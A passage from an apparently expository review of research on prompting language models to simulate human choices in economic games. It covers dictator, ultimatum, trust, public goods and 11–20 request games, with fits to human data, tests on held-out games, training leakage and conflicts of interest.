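| Bomb game | 585 | 101 | 5.8 |

Six of the seven averages are between 15 and 20. For the dictator, 505 runs produced 1,892 codes out of a possible 2,020, so at most 128 runs, about a quarter, ended before the last revision. Some of the others may have succeeded on the last revision, but the counts don't show how many. Exact hits were probably uncommon, since more runs would have ended sooner if revisions often worked. This is an inference from the totals, not a reported success rate. The task is difficult because it is hard to describe a character who gives $37, but not $35 or $40, without naming the figure.

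The bomb game doesn't fit the pattern. An average of 5.8 would mean almost every first draft led to exactly the right number of boxes, which is hard to believe. More likely, the researchers searched for fewer targets in this game, which would also help explain why its final fit is the weakest.

The next step only requires that the codes together cover the range of human choices, so exact matches matter less. The codes covered that range in every role.

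### From codes to a population

Most codes give much the same answer in all ten sessions, so the variety in a mixture comes mainly from differences between codes. The remaining problem is how often to use each code.

Let F_k(x) be the share of code k's answers that are x dollars or less, H(x) the same share for people, and w_k the weight of code k. The mixture's share at or below x is the weighted average of the codes' shares, so its Wasserstein distance from people is

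W(w) = Σ_x |Σ_k w_k F_k(x) − H(x)|.

A numerical optimiser starts from random weights and adjusts them to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L(w) = W(w) + α‖w‖, with α = 3.

Each weight must lie between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to 1. The term α‖w‖ is a penalty on the size of the weights, but the researchers don't specify which norm they use. If it is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, it always equals 1 here, so the penalty has no effect. If it is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, it equals 1 when a single code has all the weight and falls as the weight spreads out, so the penalty would favour mixtures of many codes. The choice of norm makes little difference to the fit, but it affects how much one can infer from which codes receive weight.

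A small invented example shows what the optimiser does. Suppose that 40% of people give $0, 20% give $20 and 40% give $50. An agent that always gives $50 is at a distance of 26, because 40% of the probability has to move by $50 and 20% has to move by $30 (0.4 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 26). Now suppose that the search has found three codes. One always gives $0, one always gives $50, and one gives $20 and $30 equally often. Weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 produce this distribution:

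| Gift | People | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | 40% |
| $20 | 20% | 10% |
| $30 | 0% | 10% |
| $50 | 40% | 40% |

The distance is 1 because 10% of the probability is misplaced by $10. No other weights on these three codes give a smaller distance. Reducing it further would require a more precise code for $20.

This calculation does not depend on the wording of the codes. The weights and the distance would be the same if the code for $50 described someone obsessed with round numbers instead of a fair-minded person.

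### How close the mixtures come

To test a mixture, Xie and colleagues drew 1,000 codes according to the weights and asked GPT-4o for one choice with each. They compared the result with the full human data, and did the same for the default prompt and for 1,000 randomly chosen human plays. The Wasserstein distances were:

| Role | Default prompt | Mixture of codes | Human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
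| Dictator | 25.58 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Proposer | 11.35 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Responder | 33.99 | 1.11 | 0.70 |
| Investor | 28.23 | 2.30 | 1.11 |
| Banker | 20.00 | 1.52 | 0.85 |
| Public goods | 25.49 | 2.27 | 0.21 |
| Bomb game | 16.62 | 4.78 | 0.90 |

The dictator mixture is almost as close to the full data as a sample of real players is. In five of the seven roles, the relaxed Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds no difference between the mixture and people. Even in the bomb game, the weakest case, the mixture's distance from the human data is 71% below the default's.

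The public goods distances are probably percentages of the $20 endowment, so the default would be off by about $5.10 on average and the mixture by about 45 cents. However, the 0.21 for the human sample looks like a dollar amount. Human samples in the other roles are between 0.69 and 1.11 from the full data, and on a scale one fifth as long those distances would be roughly 0.2. If so, the comparable human figure is about 1%, and the mixture is around twice as far from the data as a human sample, rather than the eleven times calculated from the table's figures as printed.

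The close fit is not very impressive, because the weights were chosen using the same human data. For the dictator, the optimiser could adjust 1,892 weights to reproduce how often people chose each of 101 possible gifts. Each role has about 12,000 human plays on average, so the weights probably don't reflect the noise of a small sample. They may still not be useful outside the game that produced them, and researchers who worry about such overfitting have turned to held-out games and to prompts based on economic theory.

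Newer models' default play still differs from people's, so such a method could still help. In *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers gave models the rules of MobLab games and asked for a first-round choice, without any codes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had average distances of 21 to 31 across nine roles, compared with 2.0 for resampled human data. GPT-4o's default distances in the table above average 23. The two sets of roles differ, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that two years of progress have brought default play closer to the human distribution. The leading general-purpose models also produced only 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation, averaged over game and survey tasks.

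### Whether the wording matters

A code might work through its meaning, or it might be an arbitrary string of words that happens to trigger a certain number. To distinguish these possibilities, Xie and colleagues took the fifty most characteristic words in each role's codes and used a linear regression to predict a code's average choice from which of those words it contained.

The words explained between 39% and 67% of the variation in choices, depending on the role, and the important words were mostly predictable. In the dictator game, "generous", "generosity" and "goodwill" went with larger gifts, while "retain", "gain" and "self" went with smaller ones. For investors, "cautious" and "conservative" went with smaller investments, and "maximize" and "return" with larger ones. Codes with similar meanings also tended to produce similar choices, which is good evidence that the codes are not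 just arbitrary triggers.

The characteristic words are weaker evidence that the codes describe motives. Some describe sizes, such as "slightly" for dictators, "moderate" and "small" for investors, and "substantial" and "threshold" for responders. Others come from the games themselves. The banker's list includes "banker" and, as its most characteristic word, "investor", while the proposer's includes "proposal", "offer" and "acceptance". The researchers write that none of the top keywords involves explicit information about the game, which is hard to reconcile with these lists. They are right that blatant cases are rare, since only seven of nearly 600 bomb-game codes mention a box.

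Another limitation is that GPT-4o picked words to suggest a particular choice and then made choices based on those words, so some agreement is unsurprising. A test with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B partly addresses this concern. When the researchers gave it the same codes, those that led to higher choices in GPT-4o tended to do so in Llama too, with significant positive rank correlations.

However, a rank correlation ignores the amounts. If Llama gave half as much as GPT-4o under every code, the correlation would be perfect, but a mixture with weights fitted to GPT-4o would produce far too small gifts when applied to Llama. Using the codes with a different model will therefore probably require fitting the weights again.

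### Using one game's codes in another

Xie and colleagues also use the codes to compare games. They convert each code into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and calculate the cosine similarity between pairs of codes, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Similarity between codes for the investor and codes for the bomb game averages 0.74, the highest for any two different roles. Codes for the dictator, proposer and responder average 0.71 to 0.73 with one another. Codes within a single role average 0.74 to 0.82.

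The researchers think the roles group this way because investing and opening boxes both involve risk, while the other three involve dividing money fairly or selfishly. That is sensible, but one could reach the same interpretation from the rules alone, and some of the grouping must be due to codes containing words from their own games.

A more demanding comparison is to take the mixture fitted to one role, weights included, and use it in another. In this table of Wasserstein distances, each row is the role in which GPT-4o played. The first column of figures is for the default prompt, and each of the others is for the mixture fitted to the role at its head:

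| Role played | Default prompt | Dictator | Proposer | Responder | Investor | Banker | Public goods | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 25.58 | **0.74** | 22.41 | 11.89 | 17.99 | 5.67 | 15.16 | 16.53 |
| Proposer | 11.95 | 17.94 | **0.92** | 10.63 | 9.38 | 17.57 | 7.28 | 8.89 |
| Responder | 32.53 | 12.77 | 9.37 | **1.11** | 14.86 | 18.73 | 15.04 | 5.63 |
| Investor | 42.78 | 8.49 | 15.29 | 25.11 | **2.30** | 13.37 | 9.60 | 19.25 |
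| Banker | 20.35 | 4.05 | 19.86 | 14.73 | 25.09 | **1.52** | 20.70 | 20.61 |
| Public goods | 24.00 | 20.83 | 8.11 | 13.78 | 8.53 | 24.88 | **2.27** | 13.68 |
| Bomb | 26.99 | 9.49 | 10.10 | 11.33 | 22.41 | 12.19 | 13.35 | **4.78** |

Of the 42 borrowed mixtures, 36 come closer to people than the default prompt does. (The default distances here differ from those in the earlier table, most of all for the investor, at 42.78 against 28.23, but the count is 36 with either set.)

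The default prompt is a weak baseline, though, because it gives nearly the same answer every time. In the invented example above, always giving $50 was at a distance of 26, while an agent that picked a random whole-dollar amount between $0 and $50 would be at a distance of about 9. So a borrowed mixture can beat the default just by spreading the answers out. Borrowed mixtures have a much larger median distance than a role's own mixture, 13.7 compared with 1.5.

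The best transfer is from the dictator to the banker, at 4.05, and the reverse is nearly as good, at 5.67. This makes sense, since both players divide money with someone who can't respond. The dictator mixture scores 20.83 in the public goods game, hardly better than the default.

As a proposer, the dictator mixture scores 17.94, worse than the default. This is probably because many dictators give nothing, so the mixture puts a lot of weight on codes about keeping everything, and an agent with such a code makes a very low offer. A selfish person who understood the ultimatum game would offer enough to avoid a refusal. If this explanation is right, those codes describe a way of acting in the dictator game better than they describe selfishness.

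The table also fits poorly with the similarity scores. Investor and bomb-game codes are the most alike in meaning, yet the investor mixture is the worst of the six borrowed mixtures for the bomb game, and the bomb-game mixture is the second worst for the investor. The best borrowed mixture for the responder is the bomb-game one, at 5.63, even though the bomb game has no other player. This may be because a responder who sets a high minimum also risks losing everything, but the grouping of games would not suggest that explanation.

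The test carries over both the codes and their weights from one game to the other, so the codes could be accurate even if the weights are wrong for the second game. Perhaps both games have the same kinds of cautious and bold people, but more of them are cautious with an investment than with boxes. The data are not enough to check this, because few players took part in more than one game.

Another kind of prompt has also produced mixed results when reused from one game to another. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had one model read records of people's play and rate each person from 0 to 10 on features such as how sharply they cut contributions after others free-ride. A second model played with these profiles in its prompt. The researchers scored the outcomes on a scale where 0 is as good as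 assuming random play and 100 is as good as a second human sample.

In public goods games, agents scored −1 without a profile, 65.5 with the best single feature from public goods records, and −68 with a profile from a request game. In the request game, players ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and earn a bonus for asking for exactly one less than their opponent. Public goods profiles, however, improved predictions for the request game. Na and colleagues suggest that this difference may arise because many rounds of contributions provide more information about a person than a single request does.

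### Whether codes reveal human motives

Xie and colleagues describe their method as a first step towards "deciphering" the motives behind human behaviour. They give three reasons to take the codes seriously as evidence about people. First, language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and so absorb connections between motives and actions. Second, the words in the codes match motives that economists had already proposed for these games. Third, the resulting groups of games make intuitive sense. But they also say there is "no guarantee" that motives and choices are connected in the model as they are in people.

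That caveat matters more than the reasons do. Economists' explanations of the dictator game are part of the human writing from which models learn. When GPT-4o explains a gift of $50 in terms of fairness, it may be repeating the textbook account. If so, its agreement with economists is not independent evidence. The transfer results give only patchy support for the groups of games.

A more basic problem is that many motives can lead to the same choice. Someone might give half to be fair, to follow a habit, to avoid guilt, to look good to the experimenter, or because half is an easy number. The search stops when a description gets GPT-4o to make the same choice, and no step checks whether the description is true of the person who made it. For example, in the search for a $0 dictator, the first code stated the motive that best explains giving nothing, but the procedure rejected it because of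 a one-dollar quirk in the model.

The search is unlikely to find some explanations for people's choices. Burton-Chellew and West, for example, argue that many people contribute to the public good because they misunderstand the game. GPT-4o is instructed to base the prompt on the meaning of the desired behaviour, which encourages it to describe a purpose rather than a mistake. The fifty most characteristic words in the public goods codes include "collective", "benefit" and "cooperative", but none that suggests confusion. If Burton-Chellew and West are right, the mixture could fit the contributions very closely and still be wrong about why many people made them.

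To choose between such explanations, researchers need evidence from people. They can change the game so that two motives would lead to different choices, as the black-box experiment did by hiding that contributions affected others. Codes could provide hypotheses for these experiments with little effort. Na and colleagues take a similar view of their profiles. They propose new human experiments on the features that predicted well, and warn that predicting well does not show that a feature measures a stable psychological trait. When they changed the models that wrote and used the profiles, different features became the most useful, so a feature's success depends partly on the model.

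Comparing populations raises the same issue. Xie and colleagues fitted mixtures of codes to five groups in Engel's dictator data: students, non-students, and people from high-income countries, middle-income countries and small-scale societies such as the Hadza and the Tsimane. They then located the weight on a map of all the codes, whose regions ChatGPT had named. For students and people in high- and middle-income countries, much of it fell in "Selfish Maximization Tactics". For small-scale societies, more fell in "Diplomatic Fairness Strategy".

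These differences follow almost automatically from the sizes of the gifts. A mixture can fit a group with many small gifts only by using codes that produce small gifts, and GPT-4o wrote most of those codes about selfish characters. The labels therefore describe the distribution of gifts but add no evidence about why players gave what they did. A Hadza player who shares equally may be following a local rule about food or thinking of what the neighbours will say, and the data would look the same in both cases.

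Accounts of the work for a wider public are less cautious. MobLab's summary of the article by Xie and colleagues is headed "Decoding the Human Mind". In *Can AI explain human behavior?* (Hindi, 2025), a University of Michigan news article, Qiaozhu Mei, one of the researchers, points out that people are often bad at explaining their own decisions and sometimes make up stories that sound good. This is a real weakness of asking them, but a code is also a plausible story about a decision, and its writer knows only the rules of the game and the choice. Mei argues more convincingly that researchers can vary a model's prompt systematically and observe the effect, which they cannot do with a person's motives.

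That argument mainly supports conclusions about models. In a related blog post, *Investigating human and LLM psychology by prompting LLMs to play experimental economics* (2025), the economist Alvin Roth notes that researchers present such studies as a way to learn about people, but that they can also be read as studies of the models' "psychology". On that reading, interpreting the keyword regressions requires no assumption about human minds. They measure how much GPT-4o's choices shift when its instructions mention goodwill or caution, which is useful to anyone writing instructions for an agent.

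Three of the four researchers have a stake in MobLab, the company that supplied the human data. Walter Yuan is its chief executive and co-founder, and Mei and Matthew Jackson are unpaid scientific advisers who own part of it. The article discloses all this, and other researchers can obtain the data to check the distances. The stake matters more for the claim about motives, because a method that could infer motives from game records would make a large collection of such records more valuable. Mei suggests in Hindi's article that teachers could adapt their methods to students' motivations and employers could design incentives around workers' behavioural traits. Both uses would require the codes to be accurate for individuals, but the study fits only the combined choices of large groups.

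## Predicting play in games not used for tuning

Xie and colleagues fitted their behavioural codes to one game at a time, and the resulting mixtures mostly did poorly in other games. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) try to build agents that can predict play in games not used for tuning. They tune prompts on published results from a few games, then test them on different ones, including many they invented so that no earlier human data would exist.

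They explain the difficulty with an imaginary dictator game. Eight people have $20 each and give $6, $6, $7, $7, $8, $8, $9 and $9. A model with the prompt "you randomly offer between $6 and $9" could reproduce these gifts perfectly. If a model with the prompt "you are self-interested but fair" does so too, the data give no reason to prefer either prompt. But if the dictators have only $5, nobody can give $6, so the first prompt makes no sense, while the second might lead to gifts of $1 or $2.

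Only testing the prompts on a game not used for tuning can expose this overfitting. Holding back part of the data from the same game, the usual safeguard in machine learning, doesn't help. If researchers tuned the prompts on four of the eight gifts and tested them on the other four, the "$6 to $9" prompt would pass, because all eight gifts come from one game.

### Tuning on some games and testing on others

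Manning and Horton's procedure has four steps:

1. Collect human data from games that plausibly involve the same motives or reasoning as the game of interest, and set some of those games aside for testing.
2. Write candidate prompts that express a theory of how people choose in such games.
3. Tune the prompts until the agents' choices match the human data from the training games, and confirm that they come closer than the default does.
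4. Run the tuned agents, unchanged, on the test games, and compare them with the default again.

The theory in step 2 narrows the search. Many different prompts lead to gifts between $6 and $9, and an unrestricted search could keep finding ones that fit the training game but fail in other games. Economists already have some reason to expect a theory of fairness to apply in more than one game. However, the researcher has to choose the theory, and Manning and Horton acknowledge that there are many ways to turn a theory into a prompt.

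They tune prompts in two ways. The **selection method** weights a fixed list of prompts, much as Xie and colleagues weighted their codes, but the list is short and people wrote it. If P is the distribution of people's choices, P_θ the distribution of the model's choices under prompt θ, and d a measure of distance, the weights w solve

min d(P, Σ w_θ P_θ), where every w_θ ≥ 0 and Σ w_θ = 1.

The **construction method** starts from a template with gaps for numbers, such as a rating from 1 to 10 for how much the player dislikes inequality. If φ stands for the numbers, the method finds the φ that solves

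min d(P, P_θ(φ)).

No formula describes how the distance changes with the numbers, so the search works by trial and error. Manning and Horton use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to decide which numbers to try next.

### Allocation games

For games about sharing money, Manning and Horton applied the construction method to data that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published in 2002. The training games were six dictator choices between two fixed splits. In one, "Left" gives 600 to the dictator and 400 to the other player, while "Right" gives 300 to the dictator and 700 to the other player. People split fairly evenly between the options in five games and all made the same choice in the sixth. GPT-4o, the model Manning and Horton use throughout, chose Right in nearly every case when it had no extra instructions.

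They measured error as the absolute difference between the share of people who chose Left and the share of agents who did, averaged over the games. The default's error was 0.42.

The template rated three traits that Charness and Rabin had used to explain their results: concern for the combined payoff, self-interest and dislike of inequality. The population consisted of three agents in equal numbers, each with its own ratings, so the search had nine numbers to set. It tried 20 combinations, five at random and fifteen that the optimiser chose. The best one had these ratings:

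| | Combined payoff | Self-interest | Dislike of inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

The error fell to 0.20. Agent 3 is a recognisable egoist, but agent 1 gives the highest possible priority to both self-interest and equality, and it is hard to picture a person like that. The ratings are probably better understood as settings that change GPT-4o's choices than as descriptions of three kinds of people.

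The test used 20 two-stage games from the same 2002 article. Person A either accepts a given split or lets person B choose between two others, and B chooses without knowing what A did. The tuned agents matched people more closely than the default did in 31 of the 40 decisions. As person A, their average error was 0.17, compared with 0.52 for the default. As person B, it was 0.15, compared with 0.29.

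The human shares that Manning and Horton reprint imply that an agent who tossed a coin for every decision would have an error of 0.21 as person A and 0.27 as person B. As person A, the tuned agents are therefore only slightly better than a coin tosser, and most of their gain over the default agents comes from no longer making the same lopsided choices. As person B, they are clearly better than both the coin tosser and the default agents.

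Manning and Horton then wrote eight new games for three players and recruited 494 people to make three decisions each, for bonuses of up to $1. In a typical game, the decision-maker can take $1.00 and leave the other two $0.75 each, or take $0.50 and leave them $1.00 each. The researchers preregistered the experiment, publicly fixing its design and the agents' settings before collecting the human data. The tuned agents' error was 0.206, about 21% below the default's 0.259.

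That is a modest gain, and predicting an even split in every game may have done as well. Everyone made the same choice in one of the eight games, so that prediction has an error of 0.5 there. Its overall error would still be no higher than 0.206 if people's choices in the other seven games were, on average, no more uneven than about 66% to 34%. Manning and Horton describe those choices as fairly even.

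They also checked whether any three ratings would have worked, using a control template that rated the player's fondness for the sitcom *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and ability to swim. No combination that the search tried beat the default, even on the training games. This shows that the content of the traits matters, but traits so unrelated to the games make a weak comparison. A template with everyday words such as "kind" and "greedy" would have been a harder test of whether economic theory adds anything to common sense.

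### The 11–20 request game

The main experiments concern strategic reasoning, where a player's best choice depends on what the opponent will do. They use the 11–20 request game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012 and Na and colleagues also used. Each player asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 shekels for asking for exactly one less than the opponent.

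Arad and Rubinstein designed the game to measure level-k reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent and asks for 20. A level-1 player expects the opponent to ask for 20, so asks for 19, hoping to earn 39. A level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and each further level asks for one less. A player's request therefore indicates how many steps ahead that player thought.

They also ran two variants. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also earns the bonus if the other asks for 11. In the costless version, any request below 20 pays 17 plus the possible bonus, so undercutting further costs nothing more. Their student players chose as follows:

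| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game (108 people) | 13% | 1% | 6% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| Cycle version (72 people) | 3% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 22% | 47% | 13% |
| Costless version (53 people) | 8% | 4% | 4% | 9% | 21% | 40% | 15% |
| Nash equilibrium, basic game | 0% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

With no extra instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 runs of the basic game. The KL divergence from people's choices was 2.7.

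Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts for the selection method. Most tell the model how many steps ahead it thinks, and the agents reason through a few possibilities before they choose. The prompt "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker" received 47% of the weight, and a similar prompt covering levels 0 to 5 received 34%. Another 11% went to a prompt about picking low numbers at random, and 6.5% to one describing a level-0 player. "You are Homo Economicus" received no weight. The mixture had a KL divergence of 0.3, and it agrees well with Arad and Rubinstein's conclusion that most of their players were at levels 0 to 3 or chose at random.

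The researchers then ran the same mixture on the two variants:

| KL divergence from people | Default | Level-k mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game (training) | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Costless version (test) | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Cycle version (test) | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The default still overwhelmingly chose 19 in the variants, but it did much better there than in the basic game because people moved towards 19. That shift may also have helped the level-k mixture. A fixed distribution halfway between people's choices in the basic game and in the cycle version would have a KL divergence of about 0.12 from each. So the low divergences show that the agents' choices were reasonably close to people's in all three games, but they don't prove that the agents adjusted to the new rules as people did.

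Three sets of prompts without any relevant theory did worse. Manning and Horton tuned one mixture of twenty historical figures, one of the sixteen Myers–Briggs personality types, and one of ten agents that each always pick a different number from 11 to 20. The optimiser gave Julius Caesar 89% of the weight in the first mixture and Confucius the rest, and it gave one personality type all of the weight in the second. Neither of these mixtures fitted even the basic game, with divergences of 2.16 and 2.36. The "always pick N" agents fitted it perfectly, as any set with a prompt for every choice can. But on both variants, all three sets were further from human play than the default.

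### A warning about human surrogates

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, had drawn a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same game. They ran it 1,000 times on each of eight models from early 2024. The advanced models' requests were mostly 19 or 20, except for GPT-3.5's, which covered the whole range. All eight distributions differed significantly from the human one.

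The researchers then tried most of the standard ways to improve a model's answers. Instructions to think step by step had little effect on the largest models. Telling a model that it was a human player or a rational one, or translating the game into Chinese, Spanish or German, changed some models' choices considerably but didn't make them reliably humanlike. Personas built from the demographic details of 143 real participants didn't make the answers more varied. When the prompt contained three example answers, the models mostly copied them. Even when GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had access to Arad and Rubinstein's article, which contains the human results, their choices still differed significantly from those results.

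The one success came from fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. GPT-4o matched people after the researchers trained it on the choices and reasons in the original article, but this only shows that a model can reproduce its training data.

Gao and colleagues also asked the models to explain their choices and found that some had misunderstood the rules. Two Claude 3 models, for example, explained their choices as if the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more. The researchers warn that success on one task does not guarantee success on another, even one that seems similar.

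Manning and Horton reply that these were the wrong techniques. A persona's age and income give a model no guidance on how to reason about an opponent, and a single instruction cannot produce a population whose members reason differently. Weighted level-k prompts provide both the guidance and the variation. This is a convincing explanation of why the demographic personas failed, and it fits Ma's finding that such personas did not produce human-like giving in the dictator game. It also shows that the failure was not a fixed limit on what prompts can do.

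The two teams disagree less about what researchers should do. Manning and Horton's own default results confirm that an untuned model is a poor substitute for people in this game, and the success of their "always pick N" agents on one task clearly doesn't carry over to others. Gao and colleagues recommend checking whether a model's choices change when, and only when, people's do, and testing on a held-out variant is one way to check. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus failed this check because they made the same choices in all three versions of the game.

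### What the model may already have read

Gao and colleagues chose the 11–20 game to reduce the risk that models would rely on memory. It is less famous than the beauty contest, another test of level-k reasoning, in which players try to guess a fraction of the group's average guess. They asked each model 100 times to state the rules of both games. The models stated the beauty contest's rules correctly 75–100% of the time and the 11–20 game's rules almost never. Other researchers had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, but memory may explain some of that apparent skill.

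A model can benefit from a text in its training data even if it cannot recite it. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) call this problem training leakage in *Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress and asked it to complete them. It completed 344 word for word, so those texts were almost certainly in its training data. When they told it to ignore any information from after a bill's introduction, it still completed 330. An instruction in the prompt therefore doesn't solve the problem, and outsiders cannot look up what a model was trained on because companies such as OpenAI don't disclose their training data.

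GPT-4o's training data may have included the human results for the old games. Charness and Rabin's results had been public for two decades before GPT-4o, and Arad and Rubinstein's for more than ten years. The level-k prompts also use the theory that Arad and Rubinstein used to explain their players' choices, so a prompt about "1, 2, and 3-level" thinkers could lead the model to draw on text about the game from its training data. The default's poor performance suggests that GPT-4o doesn't draw on the human results unprompted, but it might when given a level-k prompt.

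Ludwig and colleagues describe several ways to avoid the problem. A researcher can use a model whose weights were public before anyone wrote the test material, or use confidential documents that were never available for training. The researcher can also draw a random sample from a complete, well-defined collection. To see why this works, consider the ratio

Pr(text was in the training data | researcher chose it) / Pr(text was in the training data).

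If researchers tend to pick well-known texts, which are the ones models have read, the ratio is above 1 for those texts and the model looks better on the test than it would on the whole collection. If a random number generator picks the texts, the ratio is 1. The model may still have read some of the collection, but on average those texts make up the same share of the sample as of the collection.

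### Four new games

Manning and Horton used both new games and random sampling, starting with four new games. Three were versions of Arad and Rubinstein's games, with numbers from 1 to 10 and points instead of shekels, and the fourth used numbers from 1 to 7. They preregistered the experiment, collected the agents' choices, and then recruited 955 people through the online platform Prolific to play one game each. Each person had a one in ten chance of being paid their points in dollars.

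The level-k mixture, with the weights from the basic 11–20 game, had a KL divergence from people's play that was 53% to 73% lower than the default's, depending on the game. But by the Wasserstein distance, the default was slightly better in the costless version.

The historical figures, personality types and "always pick N" agents were each no better than the default in at least two of the four games. This was to be expected for the "always pick N" agents, because Manning and Horton left their instructions unchanged, and an agent told to always pick 17 has no valid move in a game where the highest choice is 10.

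A better baseline is the original human data with 10 subtracted from every choice, which is what "always pick N" agents would produce if sensibly translated. People on Prolific played differently from Arad and Rubinstein's students, although level-k theory predicts that the shifted data should match their play, because the steps of reasoning are the same in both sets of games. In the basic game, the Prolific players most often chose 8, which is one step of reasoning fewer than the students' 17, and their choices were more evenly spread. The agents predicted the Prolific players' choices better than the shifted student data did in the basic and cycle versions, but not in the costless version.

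That is an impressive result for agents tuned on those students' choices. It also suggests the agents' success doesn't come from level-k theory alone, since players with fixed levels would have made the same choices as before. Either GPT-4o adapted its reasoning to the new description of the game in a roughly human way, or its mixture happened to be more spread out than the students' choices, which put it closer to the new players' choices.

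### A random sample from 883,320 games

Four games that the researchers picked themselves are not enough to establish how well the agents predict in general, so Manning and Horton defined a large family of games and sampled from it. In each game, two players each choose a whole number from a given range and receive points based on it, plus a possible bonus. Six features vary: the lowest number, the highest number, the size of the bonus, how the basic points depend on the number, the rule for earning the bonus, and a gap that some of the rules use. In one example, players choose a number from 5 to 14, receive two points fewer than their number, and both earn 10 more if their numbers differ by exactly 6.

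The combinations produce 883,320 different games. Some reward players for choosing the same number, some reward them for choosing different numbers, and some let only one player win the bonus. The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people on Prolific, about three per game. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. The level-k mixture kept its weights from the basic 11–20 game. The researchers had fixed those weights months before they created this family of games.

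With three people per game, no one can estimate the human distribution in any single game. Manning and Horton instead compare how much probability two models gave to the choices that people actually made. For each game they calculate

Λ = average of ln[P_agents(y) / P_rival(y)] over the human choices y,

and then average Λ over the games. If two people make choices to which the agents gave 20% and 5%, while the rival gave 10% to both, the logarithms are ln 2 and −ln 2 and the models tie. The exponential of the overall average is the typical ratio between the two probabilities.

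Like the KL divergence, this measure fails if a model gives zero probability to something a person did, so the researchers assume that players follow the model 80% of the time and choose at random otherwise. With K possible choices, a model's probability P(y) becomes 0.8 · P(y) + 0.2/K.

Besides the default, they used two comparison models from economics. One was the Nash equilibrium, with a standard procedure for choosing among equilibria when a game has several. The other was the cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k reasoning in which level-0 players choose at random and everyone else responds to a mix of all the lower levels. They didn't add more random play to this model because it already includes enough. They took its one free parameter from earlier research because they had no data to fit it. They added this comparison after other researchers suggested it, so it was not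 part of the preregistered plan.

On average, the agents assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as the default did, 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model. They predicted choices better than the default in 72% of games, and they were not significantly worse than any alternative under any of the eleven bonus rules.

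The agents typically gave the option a person chose only 1.22 times the probability that uniform guessing would. In a game with ten options, that is about 12% instead of 10%. The agents' advantage over each of the three main rivals was larger, so all three rivals did worse than uniform guessing on this measure.

The ratios also depend on how much random play the researchers assume:

| Assumed random play | Default | Nash equilibrium | Cognitive hierarchy | Uniform guess |
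|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.95 | 2.52 | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 1.74 | 1.85 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 20% | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| 30% | 1.41 | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.24 |

The agents predict play best in every row, but the size of their advantage over the Nash equilibrium depends largely on how much random play is assumed. Equilibrium predictions are often very confident, and a logarithmic measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily unless a lot of random play is added.

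Scoring the same data by each method's single most likely option reverses part of the ranking. The Nash equilibrium's top option matched people's choice 30.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the cognitive hierarchy model, 24.3% for the agents, 16.8% for the default and about 9% for a random guess. The agents were ahead when their top three options were counted, at 53% compared with about 50% for both economic models. So the agents better describe the range of things people might do, but either economic model is a better source for a single best guess.

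Random sampling makes these averages valid for all 883,320 games, including the ones nobody played. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.54 runs from about 1.48 to 1.59, and it applies to the whole family. This would be true even if GPT-4o had read about some of the games, for the reason that Ludwig and colleagues give. It doesn't require many people per game either. If n is the number of games and m the number of people in each, the variance of the average Λ is

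(1/n) · [variance of Λ between games + (variance within a game)/m],

so adding games reduces both parts, while adding people to each game reduces only one.

The guarantee covers an average over one family of games. It doesn't ensure a good prediction for any particular game or extend to games outside the family. None of the 883,320 games involves giving money away or paying into a common pool, so the large test provides no direct evidence about the dictator game or the public goods game. Manning and Horton introduce their method with the problem of predicting a new public goods game from dictator data, but they never run that test. Their evidence on sharing comes from the allocation games, where the gains on new games were small.

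Manning and Horton disclose on the paper's first page that they both have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software they used to run the simulations, and that Horton is an economic adviser to Anthropic. Preregistration limits how far these interests could have influenced the main comparisons, since the agents' answers and the analysis were fixed before any human played. *Econometrica* has asked them to revise and resubmit the paper.

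### When agents can replace participants

Good predictions of people's choices are not always enough to replace a human experiment. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish two ways to justify using simulated participants. In the more common one, heuristic validation, researchers show that agents resemble people in some studies and then trust them in similar ones. Hullman and colleagues accept this for exploratory work, such as choosing which experiment to run, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

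They set out two conditions for simply substituting agents for people, based on the work of Ludwig and colleagues. The first is no training leakage. They cite Manning and Horton's random sampling as a legitimate way around leakage for estimating how accurately a model predicts. Such care is rare. In a review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants, only one had tested predictions on new scenarios.

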